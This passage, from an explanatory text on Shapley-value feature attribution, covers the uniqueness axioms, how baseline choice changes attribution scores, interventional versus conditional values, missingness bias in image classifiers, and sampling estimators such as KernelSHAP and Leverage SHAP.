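Here z_i is 1 if element i is present and 0 if not, φ_i is its score, and φ₀ is the output with no elements present. Three of the six methods already used Shapley values. Another, LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs for altered versions of the input. The other two, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass scores backward through a neural network.

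They then asked for three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires an element already missing from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that an element's score not fall when the model changes so that the element's marginal contributions stay the same or increase. They claimed that only Shapley values have all three properties, and that any method of this form not based on Shapley values must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

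The claim is wrong as stated. Consistency is essentially Young's strong monotonicity, but Young's theorem also assumes symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee argued was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample using the model x1·x2·x3, with all three inputs equal to 1 in the explicand and 0 when removed. If we always add the inputs in the order x1, x2, x3 and score each by the change in output, the third input scores 1 and the other two score 0, whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

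This fixed-order method has all three properties. Its scores add up to the full change in output, and a missing element scores zero. It is also consistent, because each element's score is one of its marginal contributions, so if none of those falls, the score cannot fall either. The theorem holds once symmetry is added to the list. The counterexample therefore weakens the case for Shapley values only slightly, since few analysts would want scores that depend on how they numbered the inputs. But the 2017 paper was wrong to claim that completeness and consistency rule out every alternative.

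### Why the theorem does not select one attribution method

Even with symmetry restored, Shapley's theorem determines how to average the marginal contributions for a given value function v, but not how to get v from the model.

In the "1 OR 1" example, the scores depend on how hidden values are handled. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat 0 and 1 as equally likely for a hidden value. With both values hidden, the average output is 3/4, and knowing either one raises it to 1. Each value has a dividend of 1/4 and the pair has a dividend of −1/4, so each value scores 1/8. With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1 and each value scores 1/2. Both sets of scores are Shapley values for the same prediction and satisfy all four axioms.

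Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this multiplicity means the uniqueness result is no reason to prefer any particular method. They also point out that the axioms are about v, while the analyst cares about the model f. With some value functions, an element that the model never uses can still change v, so the dummy axiom does not guarantee it a score of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi solve this by stating the axioms in terms of the model, the explicand and the baseline. An element is a dummy if the model's output doesn't depend on it, and linearity applies to sums of models. This makes it harder to prove that only one method satisfies the axioms, because a model's inputs can take values between the baseline and the explicand, while Shapley's players are either present or absent. Infinitely many methods satisfy the four original axioms in this setting, so they add two more.

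Affine scale invariance means that an input's units and zero point should not affect the scores. Suppose a model takes temperature as an input, with a baseline of 20°C and an explicand of 30°C. If an engineer rewrites the model to accept Fahrenheit, these temperatures become 68°F and 86°F, and the score for temperature should not change.

Under demand monotonicity, if a model's output never falls as an input rises, raising that input alone should never lower its score. For example, suppose a model's predicted disease progression never falls as body mass index rises. If two patients differ only in body mass index, its score should be at least as high for the patient with the higher index.

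Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the Baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry, linearity, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, subject to minor technical conditions. Their proof turns attribution into a problem economists had already solved, in which people demand different amounts of a good and share the cost of producing it. In that problem the baseline is zero, no demand is negative, and the cost never falls when someone demands more.

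The axioms let us convert a model that doesn't have this form. Affine scale invariance lets us shift every baseline value to zero and reverse the direction of any input that would otherwise be negative. If the output still falls as some inputs rise, we can add a linear function steep enough to make the sum rise everywhere. The original model is then the sum minus the linear function, and neither of these functions ever falls. An existing theorem gives unique scores for each function, and linearity requires the model's scores to be the sum's scores minus the linear function's scores.

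This result supports a particular method more strongly than the 1953 theorem does, because it covers the step from the model to the value function. It still depends on accepting demand monotonicity, and Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness result that uses a different property instead. The result also takes the baseline as given. If we change F's baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), the output still rises from 0 to 8. But b now has the same value in the baseline and the explicand, so the scores change from 2, 3 and 3 to 2, 0 and 6.

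## What should stand in for a removed input?

Changing one value in F's baseline changed b's score from 3 to 0. The same can happen in any model. If an element has the same value in the baseline and the explicand, replacing it changes nothing, so its marginal contributions are all zero, and so is its score under both single removal and the Shapley value. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the model ignores the element or that the baseline matches it.

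### Black, grey, blurred and random images

A common baseline for photographs is an all-black image. Black pixels then score zero even if they make up the object that the model recognized. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale, where the map of scores leaves out the black parts of the animal. The paper uses Integrated Gradients, which sums the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the explicand. This method doesn't remove elements, but an element that matches its baseline value still scores zero, because it multiplies the element's summed gradients by the difference between the element's two values. A baseline of any other single color has the same problem with pixels of that color.

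In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 75.56% of the test images correctly. With an all-black baseline, dark pixels received very little of the total attribution, although the explained images contained many of them. When the researchers instead averaged over 1,000 baselines drawn at random from the training images, dark pixels received a large share. They found the same bias in Integrated Gradients and in a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. A black baseline gives a black pixel zero attribution whatever the network does with it, which is reason enough to distrust the maps made with that baseline. The comparison cannot prove that the averaged maps are right, because nobody knows how much attribution the dark pixels should receive.

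Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives, each with a drawback of its own:

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One color | Fill the image with black, grey or an average color | Pixels of that color score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel as far as possible from its value in the explicand | Preserves much of the explicand's content |
| Blur | Smooth the explicand | Pixels that resemble their neighbors tend to score low |
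| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel at random | Some pixels match by chance, so the map varies from draw to draw |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the explicand | Small amounts of noise leave the explicand recognizable |
| Training images | Use many other photographs and average the scores | Takes more samples to give stable scores |

Covert and colleagues' rule that removed values must not affect the output excludes blurring and two of the other baselines. Light Gaussian noise leaves the object visible. The maximum-distance baseline turns dark pixels white and light pixels black, which keeps the outlines intact, as in a photographic negative.

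To choose between the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with an average color or with blurred pixels, and recorded how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. In another test, they covered a box around the center of each map, and every baseline did about the same, only slightly better than random maps. Objects tend to be near the middle of photographs, so even a random map's center falls in roughly the right place.

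These tests must also replace pixels with something, so they partly measure whether the baseline and the test use similar substitutes. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

Newer comparisons haven't settled on one either. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a small convolutional network, using a score called DiffID for which higher is better:

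| Method | Zero image | Average color | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
| GIG, a variant | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| SIG, the paper's own variant | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

Using a blurred baseline instead of zeros almost doubles the result for Integrated Gradients. However, each method does best with a different baseline, so an analyst can use such a table to pick a baseline only for a particular method.

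*OperatorSHAP* (2026) compares two baselines for explaining neural operators, which are networks that predict solutions to physical equations. One baseline is zeros, which treats a region as absent, and the other is the average of the sample, which keeps the total amount of material the same. When each baseline had its own explainer and its own reference values, the two scored about equally well on faithfulness. The paper still cautions that maps from different baselines need not correlate. Two maps can disagree and both score well on such a test, because each is accurate about a different comparison.

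### Zero and average values in tables

In a table, zero is often a meaningful value. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Replacing a patient's blood sugar with zero gives the model a fatal reading instead of a missing one. If a patient's recorded blood sugar were zero, that entry would get no credit for the model's prediction of danger under a baseline of zeros.

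The column's average is a safer choice, but it has the same problem, because an input whose value is already average gets zero attribution. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) shows how misleading this can be when some of a patient's data is missing. The study predicted which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. It hid up to four kinds of measurement (MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype), filled the gaps, and calculated the share of total absolute attribution that went to the hidden measurements.

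When Kamalov filled in the hidden measurements with averages and used an average baseline, those measurements necessarily received 0.000 of the attribution, because the filled-in values were identical to the baseline. When a sample of real patients replaced the average baseline, the hidden measurements' share was 0.178 for the same models. The share reached 0.417 when all four kinds of measurement were hidden.

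Kamalov calls this phantom attribution because the credit goes to values that nobody measured. A doctor who read the scores might well conclude that a PET scan had contributed to the prognosis. But the larger figure may describe the model more accurately. The model did receive an average PET value, which can raise or lower the output compared with other patients' values. The other score is 0.000 only because the analyst compared the average with itself.

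### Real cases as baselines

A real case makes a more natural baseline than a row of zeros. With another applicant as the baseline, we ask why the model gave this applicant a lower score than that one, rather than why the score was low. The attribution then divides up the difference between the two real applicants' scores.

Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to a rejected loan applicant. The applicant could finish high school but could not become younger, so an explanation that gives most of the credit to age is of little use. The analyst can instead choose a baseline with the applicant's own values for age and everything else that can't change. These elements then score zero, and the whole difference in output goes to elements the applicant can change.

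The zeros result from the design, so they don't mean that the model ignores age. A lender could use the same trick to hide a heavy reliance on age, and someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee show that scores can depend heavily on the comparison group. They trained a network on a US health survey to predict whether people would die within fifteen years, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex had large scores. When he was compared only with older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because being active is less common among older people. They recommend choosing comparison groups by characteristics that people cannot change, and grouped the survey's participants into eight clusters by age and sex.

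The older-men baselines also did much better when the researchers removed the top-ranked elements and measured the change in output. But that test replaced the removed values with the average for older men, so it was bound to favor scores based on the same comparison.

Sometimes the problem determines the baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with banks that run a forecast twice and need to explain why the results differ. The first run's inputs are the baseline and the second run's inputs are the explicand. Using a wider range of baselines would be a mistake here, because the scores would then add up to the gap between the second run and an average reference forecast, rather than the gap between the two runs.

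Sarpong and Commey argue that such dependence on the baseline is correct behavior, and a failure only if analysts leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only possible ones. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes earlier work consistent with this view, in which Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave almost identical results when they shared a baseline, while changing the baseline could alter the attributions greatly. This defense works well for the 74-year-old, because somebody might want either comparison. It works less well for photographs, because hardly anyone wants to know why a classifier responded differently to a whale than to a black rectangle. Analysts use the rectangle mainly because an image has no obvious neutral value.

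### What blacked-out patches do to a classifier

Even a sensible baseline can produce strange inputs when we mix it with the explicand. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain and colleagues measured how image classifiers respond to such mixtures. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two classifiers of similar size. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides filters across a complete image, so they had to paint the removed patches black. They could leave the patches out for ViT-S, a vision transformer, because it splits an image into patches and processes them as a set.

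With half of each image blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently classifying the mask, since a grid of black squares resembles a crossword puzzle. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and after they removed a quarter of the image, most had little to do with the original ones. The transformer kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the same contrast, with ResNet-50 assigning masked images to plausible but wrong classes.

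Jain and colleagues then tested how fill color affects explanations by running LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered images, with eight different colors. For ResNet-50, the top patches under one color agreed with those under another barely more often than random patches would. The transformer's explanations had to be the same for every color, because its patches were left out instead of filled in.

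They also removed each explanation's top patches to see how soon the classifier's prediction changed. ResNet-50's own explanations did no better than random ones. But the test blacks out patches too, and ResNet-50's prediction changes whichever patches are removed, so the test could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The result therefore doesn't prove that the explanations were worthless.

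The same problem should affect Shapley values, which use similar images. When a patch is added in a random order, half of the other patches are missing on average. Single removal is less prone to it because it alters only one patch at a time. Sridhar and colleagues support this difference with their finding that the bias was strongly related to the share of the input missing.

One remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete images. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, it changed its answers much less readily, and its own explanations did better than the alternatives. Sridhar and colleagues give an example in which a transformer correctly detects a tumor in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumor visible. Their remedy takes less computation than retraining. They left the model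 unchanged and fitted a linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected answer for a partly covered input would match the model's answer for the complete one.

They tested the correction on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It consistently reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did. On brain scans, it also improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced. Models with built-in support for missing values were an unreliable alternative, because this support made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Leaving elements out worked well for Jain and colleagues' transformer, but it evidently doesn't work as well for every model that accepts incomplete inputs.

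Both remedies change what the analyst is explaining. A retrained network is a different model from the one in use. The linear correction is a smaller change, but it alters the outputs for incomplete inputs, since Sridhar and colleagues fitted it to predict the original answer from the remaining input.

### Averaging over many baselines

Rather than look for one good baseline, an analyst can use many. The interventional Shapley value is the average of the Baseline Shapley values over baselines drawn from a data distribution D, such as the rows of the training data. We can get the same scores by averaging first, with the value function

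v(S) = average of f(x_S; x'_rest) over baselines x' drawn from D

Chen, Lundberg and Lee prove that the two procedures are equivalent. With this value function, a marginal contribution is the difference between two averages over the same baselines, which equals the average of the differences. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, so averaging before or after calculating it gives the same result. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

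Suppose half the rows in a dataset are (1, 0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1, 1), and we want to explain F's output of 8 for (1, 1, 1). The scores are 0, 3 and 3 against the baseline (1, 0, 0), and all zero against (1, 1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are the averages of these scores, 0, 1.5 and 1.5. They add up to 3, which is 8 minus the average output of 5.

Using the average row, (1, 0.5, 0.5), as a single baseline saves time. F's output there is 3.5, and b and c score 2.25 each. The two methods give different answers here because F multiplies b by c, and because no row in the data looks like the average one. The shortcut is safe for linear models, where the two methods always agree.

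Averaging over baselines reduces the problem with matching values, because an element gets zero attribution only from the baselines it matches. But with 1,000 baselines, each coalition takes 1,000 model calls instead of one.

The analyst also has to decide whether to draw complete rows or each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice matters, using the model x1·x2 and a dataset in which half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the explicand (1, 1), drawing complete rows gives an average output of 0.5 and scores of 0.25 each. Drawing the columns separately also produces the baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data, so the average output falls to 0.25 and the scores rise to 0.375 each.

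### Replacing values with likely ones

Drawing complete rows keeps the baselines realistic, but mixing a baseline's values with the applicant's can still produce an unrealistic row. If an applicant is 20 years old and we replace only the length of employment, we may get a 20-year-old who has worked for 40 years.

The conditional Shapley value avoids this by averaging only over cases that agree with the explicand on the kept elements:

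v(S) = average of f(x') over cases x' drawn from D with x'_S = x_S

To calculate this from a dataset, we find the rows that match the explicand on every element in S and average the model's output over them. The result is the average over the whole dataset when S is empty, as in the interventional version, and f(x) when S contains every element. Both kinds of score therefore add up to the same total, but they can divide it very differently.

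Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that has two inputs, x and y, and outputs y². It ignores x completely. The data contains three kinds of case:

| How common | x | y | Output, y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely rare | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The explicand is the rare case, x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is about 2.5, so the scores have to add up to 22.5.

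If we learn x first, the conditional average rises from 2.5 to 25, because the only case with x = 5 also has y = 5. Learning y afterward adds nothing, so x gets all 22.5. If we learn y first, y gets all 22.5 instead. Averaging over the two orders gives x and y 11.25 each.

The interventional score for x is 0 because changing x never affects the output. The score for y is 22.5, the average of the output's rise of 24 against a baseline with y = 1 and its rise of 21 against a baseline with y = 2.

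The calculation is correct, since we can infer from x = 5 that the output is 25. But suppose a regulator forbids a lender to use x, and the lender complies. An auditor who computed conditional Shapley values would find that x accounts for half the prediction and might accuse the lender of breaking the rule.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi explained the diabetes model's predictions for 20 patients. Baseline Shapley gave scores of zero to the seven columns the model doesn't use, but the conditional method gave them nonzero scores.

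Some of that credit comes from how they estimated the averages. Many medical measurements are so precise that no two patients share a value. If all ten of a patient's values are unique, keeping any single element leaves only that patient's own row to average, so the first element in any order gets the whole difference and the rest get nothing. All ten elements then receive the same score. For the patient with a prediction of 200, each would get 4.6 of the 46 points, and the seven unused columns would together get 32.2.

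To reduce the problem, Sundararajan and Najmi counted patients as matching if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. The scores depended on which threshold they used, and they found no clear reason to prefer one. The equal scores for all ten columns are therefore an effect of sparse data, whereas the equal split in the y² example would remain even with unlimited data, because we could still infer y from x. Exact conditional averages are also hard to compute in general.

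Conditional scores can also fall when the model's output rises. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is 100x + y and three cases are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the explicand from (1, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers y's score from about 16.1 to about −7.9. In these cases, y is 0 only when x is 1, which adds 100 to the output, so y = 0 gets some of the credit for x.

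Their claim that the conditional method also violates linearity depends on which inputs are scored for each model. They add the model x to the model y² and find that y scores 13.25 for the sum, while its separate scores are 22.5 for y² and 0 for x. However, they calculated the separate scores as if each model had only one input. If we score both inputs every time, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The same failure occurs in a forest if each tree is scored using only the columns it contains, but not if all the trees share one list of inputs.

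### The case against each method

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) summarizes the dispute over these methods. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye et al., 2020) objects to random replacement because it ignores how elements depend on each other. A typical result is a 20-year-old with 40 years of work experience. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, and every interventional score depends on outputs like these.

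On the other side, *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing and colleagues, 2020) and *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) use simple linear models to show that the conditional method can't distinguish correlated elements with different effects on the output. Lu also cites Kumar and colleagues for the objection that random replacement creates unrealistic inputs.

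An extreme case makes the argument about linear models easy to check. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, and are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. We explain three models at (1, 1):

| Model | Conditional scores | Interventional scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2x1 + 2x2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3x1 + x2 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| 4x1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

Each input determines the other, so the conditional method splits the credit equally whatever the coefficients are. The interventional scores follow the coefficients exactly, but computing them requires running each model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. This is harmless for linear models, because a linear formula behaves the same way everywhere, but a neural network may behave differently on inputs that never occur.

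If the elements are independent, both kinds of replacement give the same scores, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove. The kept elements then provide no information about the removed ones, so likely replacements are the same as random ones. If the elements are strongly dependent, the two scores for an element can differ by any factor. Sarpong and Commey point this out for an element that is perfectly correlated with another.

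Lu compared the methods on text classifiers, using two language models (BERT and RoBERTa), five datasets and 1,000 substitutes for each coalition. One test sentence was a film review, "plot is fun but confusing". After "brief" replaced "confusing", changing "plot" to "practice" raised the predicted probability of a negative review from 0.03 to 0.51. The word "practice" was supposed to stand for missing information, but it had a large effect of its own.

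Random substitutes gave more faithful rankings than likely ones on three of the five datasets. The likely substitutes came from a general language model, and when Lu trained that model further on each dataset's text, its substitutes produced clearly better rankings. So at least part of the conditional method's disadvantage came from poor guesses about which words were likely. The faithfulness tests replaced words with padding, a third kind of substitute that may favor one of the other two.

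### True to the model or true to the data

A common proposal for settling the dispute is to treat the two methods as answers to different questions. Interventional scores describe how the model's output responds to each input ("true to the model"), while conditional scores describe what can be learned about the output from each input ("true to the data"). Sturmfels and colleagues give an example in which two columns are highly correlated and a model uses only the first. A method that gives all the credit to the first column describes the model correctly, even though the second column contains nearly the same information.

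The y² example fits this proposal well. If we ask whether the model uses x, the interventional score of 0 is correct and the conditional score of 11.25 is misleading. The conditional score instead reflects that someone who knew only x could predict the output. A regulator might reasonably care about both questions. A lender's model that never reads an applicant's sex may still treat men and women differently because it uses a column closely related to sex. The interventional score for sex would be zero, while the conditional score could reveal the connection but not whether the model used sex directly.

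Models F and G are a harder test. With the dataset from before, in which half the rows are (1, 0, 0) and half are (1, 1, 1), element a is always 1 and scores zero. The value functions for b and c are:

| Kept elements | F, interventional | G, interventional | F, conditional | G, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| b only | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| c only | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| b and c | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

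The conditional value functions are identical. F and G differ only when exactly one of b and c is 1, and the data contains no such rows. The interventional value functions do differ, so single removal gives b a score of 3 in F and 0 in G. (The Shapley values are 1.5 for b and for c in every column, so they hide the difference here too.)

The interventional method therefore correctly distinguishes F from G, which are different formulas. But they give the same output on every input in this dataset. Someone who only wants to understand how the model treats real cases can ignore the difference unless the data changes or somebody starts altering b without altering c. "True to the model" covers the model's behavior both on realistic inputs and on inputs that may never occur, and interventional scores mix the two.

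Sridhar and colleagues warn that people can exploit this gap, using a model's odd behavior on altered inputs to conceal its use of race or gender. For instance, a lender could build a model that applies a discriminatory rule to realistic applications and a harmless rule to impossible ones. Most of the mixtures used to compute an interventional score are impossible applications, so the effect of race could be spread thinly over all the columns. An auditor who computed the scores correctly would still learn very little about how the lender treats its customers.

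Likewise, conditional scores are "true to the data" only if they are based on good estimates of which values are likely. In the diabetes example with unique values, all ten columns got equal scores, which were true to neither the model nor the data.

People often want to know what would happen if they changed something in the world, and the proposal doesn't address that either. Suppose a rejected applicant finishes high school. The interventional method changes the diploma but not income, although a diploma may well lead to a better-paid job. The conditional method adjusts income, but also everything else that tends to go with a diploma, such as the parents' education, which the applicant's diploma cannot affect. According to Lu, Watson (2022) argues that substitutes should follow the actual causes, so that changing one element changes only what depends on it. That would answer the applicant's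 question, but it requires knowing which columns cause which others, and analysts rarely do.

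## How are Shapley values estimated from a limited number of model calls?

An exact Shapley value needs the output for every coalition, which soon takes too many model calls:

| Elements, d | Coalitions, 2^d | Time at one millisecond per call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^19 years |

The structure of some models, such as decision trees, lets analysts calculate Shapley values exactly without running the model on every coalition. Analysts can also train a network to predict the values. Otherwise, they run the model on a sample of coalitions and estimate the values from the outputs.

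### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator draws some of the possible orders at random. For each sampled order, it switches the elements one at a time from their baseline values to their explicand values, as in the exact calculation. It then averages each element's marginal contributions over the sampled orders.

The first order takes d + 1 calls. Each later order takes d − 1, because the outputs at the baseline and the explicand are already known. With 100 elements, 100 orders take 9,902 calls. Even after a single order, the estimates are complete, meaning they sum to the difference between the outputs at the explicand and the baseline.

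Individual scores are less reliable. In F, b gets 0 in half of the orders and 6 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 3. The standard error of its average score is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of sampled orders, which gives 0.3 after 100 orders and 0.03 after 10,000. Each additional decimal place of precision requires 100 times as many model calls.

A simple improvement is to run each order backward as well. The order a, b, c gives b and c scores of 0 and 6, and the order c, b, a gives them 6 and 0, so both average exactly 3. Averaging the two orders gives exact Shapley values for any model whose interactions involve at most two elements, since each member of a pair comes last in one of the two orders. This doesn't hold for larger groups. If three elements add 6 only when all are present, an order and its reverse give them 3, 0 and 3 instead of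 2 each.

Permutation sampling also gets little information from each call, because the output for a coalition affects only the scores of the element that has just joined and the one that joins next. With a hundred elements, that output contributes nothing to the other 98 scores.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, uses every call for every score. It samples coalitions, records v for each, and fits the linear function g from that paper to the results, with φ₀ as the constant and the scores φ_i as the coefficients. The fit minimizes the squared differences between g and v, and a coalition of size s gets the weight

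1 / ( s(d − s) · C(d,s) )

where C(d,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten elements, the weight is 1/90 for a coalition of one element and 1/6,300 for a coalition of five.

The formula divides by zero at the empty and full coalitions, which amounts to giving them infinite weight. KernelSHAP therefore requires g to match v exactly at both. This sets φ₀ to v(none) and makes the scores add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates are complete no matter how few coalitions are sampled.

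With three elements, every coalition of one or two elements has the same weight, 1/6, so we can do the fit to F by hand. The output for b alone is 0, so the squared error is φ_b². The output for a and c is 2. All three scores must add up to 8, so the fitted value for a and c is 8 − φ_b, and the squared error is (6 − φ_b)². Written this way, the errors for the other coalitions don't depend on φ_b, so we only need to minimize the sum of these two, which is smallest at φ_b = 3. The same calculation gives 3 for c and 2 for a.

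These are the Shapley values, and a fit that includes all coalitions gives the Shapley values for any v. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) traces this result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues.

We can see why by taking the best fit and moving a little credit from element j to element i. The total stays the same, so the constraints still hold. The fitted value changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two elements. Because the original fit is optimal, the weighted errors of the coalitions with i but not j must have the same sum as those of the coalitions with j but not i.

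Now let T be any set of other elements. The fitted values for "T with i" and "T with j" differ by exactly φ_i − φ_j. The errors therefore balance only if φ_i − φ_j equals a weighted average of v(T with i) − v(T with j) over all sets T. After scaling to add up to 1, KernelSHAP's weight for T is

|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same weighted average. The difference between any two KernelSHAP coefficients therefore equals the difference between the corresponding Shapley values. The coefficients and the Shapley values also have the same total, so each coefficient equals its Shapley value.

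For b and a in F, the average has two terms. When T is empty, the term is v(b) − v(a) = −2. When T contains c, it is v(b and c) − v(a and c) = 4. Each term has a weight of 1/2, so b's score is 1 higher than a's.

### Leverage SHAP

With only a sample of coalitions, the regression coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values, and their accuracy depends on which coalitions are in the sample. KernelSHAP draws each coalition with probability proportional to its regression weight. With 100 elements, nearly a fifth of the draws are coalitions of either 1 or 99 elements.

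Musco and Witter consider this rule a heuristic and replace it with one based on leverage scores, which measure how much each observation can influence a regression's fit. They prove that a coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1/C(d,s), so Leverage SHAP picks a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. Sizes one and 99 together now get about 2% of the draws. The method adjusts the regression weights to compensate for the new sampling rule, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

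They also prove that if the number of calls grows roughly as d log d, the fit is very likely to be almost as close to v as the best linear function. The scores' accuracy also depends on the model, because the bound on their error is looser when even the best linear function fits v badly. Their experiments showed the same pattern.

In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the shap package. Unlike basic KernelSHAP, the optimized version avoids repeating coalitions and uses paired sampling, which pairs each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the elements it leaves out. On the Communities dataset, with ten model calls per element, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.0231 for the optimized version and 0.0139 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP therefore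 came from avoiding repeats and pairing coalitions. In a separate test, pairing alone cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

### Fitting more than a linear function

The best linear fit to F is 2a + 3b + 3c. It is off by 3 for each of the four coalitions that contain exactly one of b and c. These errors cancel out when the regression includes every coalition, but in a small sample they can shift the scores from their true values. A function that fits v more closely has smaller errors, so the scores tend to shift less.

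*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of elements to the regression. Including the product bc makes the fit to F exact, with coefficients of 2 for a, 0 for b, 0 for c and 6 for bc. PolySHAP then splits each product's coefficient equally among its members, as the Shapley value does with dividends, which gives 2 for a, 3 for b and 3 for c. The paper proves that this method gives the exact Shapley values when the regression includes all coalitions, whichever products the analyst adds.

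However, a hundred elements form 161,700 triples, and the regression needs at least as many calls as it has coefficients. Its running time also grows with the square of the number of coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 value functions, from image classifiers to house prices. Adding products made the estimates more accurate when there were enough calls to fit them. For inputs with 60 or more elements, they could add only a small share of the triples, and the gains were modest.

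RegressionMSR, from Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaces the linear function with an ensemble of decision trees. The trees serve as a surrogate h, a simpler function that approximates v and whose own Shapley values are easy to calculate. Because the Shapley value is linear,

score for v = score for h + score for (v − h)

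The first term is exact, so only the second needs sampling. RegressionMSR estimates it with maximum sample reuse (MSR), which rewrites the Shapley formula as a weighted sum of individual outputs instead of differences between outputs. An output counts positively toward the score of each element in the coalition and negatively toward the score of every other element, so each call contributes to all d scores.

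By itself, MSR is very noisy because its error depends on the size of the outputs, not on how much they differ. Adding 1,000 to F would leave every marginal contribution unchanged but make the MSR estimates much worse. Subtracting a good surrogate solves this because the differences between v and h are small.

The trees fit the coalitions they were trained on more closely than other coalitions, so correcting them with the same data would understate their errors. Witter and colleagues therefore offer a version that trains the trees on some of the calls and corrects them with the rest, then swaps the roles and averages the results. This makes the estimates unbiased, meaning they would be right on average over many repetitions. In their experiments on eight datasets, the error of RegressionMSR was up to 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4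 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few calls, the trees had too little data to learn from, and KernelSHAP did better.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for all of these regression methods, the main part of the error depends only on how the estimator draws coalitions and which surrogate it uses, explicitly or implicitly. KernelSHAP has an implicit linear surrogate, and plain MSR has a surrogate of zero. For a given choice of both, the mean squared error falls as one over the number of calls, so the typical error falls as one over the square root of that number, as in permutation sampling. A better surrogate reduces the error at every budget, but halving the remaining error still takes about four times as many calls.

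Liu and colleagues use this result to design an estimator called EASE. It uses some of its model calls to fit a first surrogate, then draws more of the coalitions where that surrogate's errors matter most. EASE had lower error than existing estimators in their experiments.

### Why paired sampling works

Researchers used paired sampling for years without a general explanation of why it helped so much. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, found one by splitting the value function into two parts. Writing S' for the complement of S, the parts are:

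odd part: v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(S') ] / 2

even part: v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(S') ] / 2

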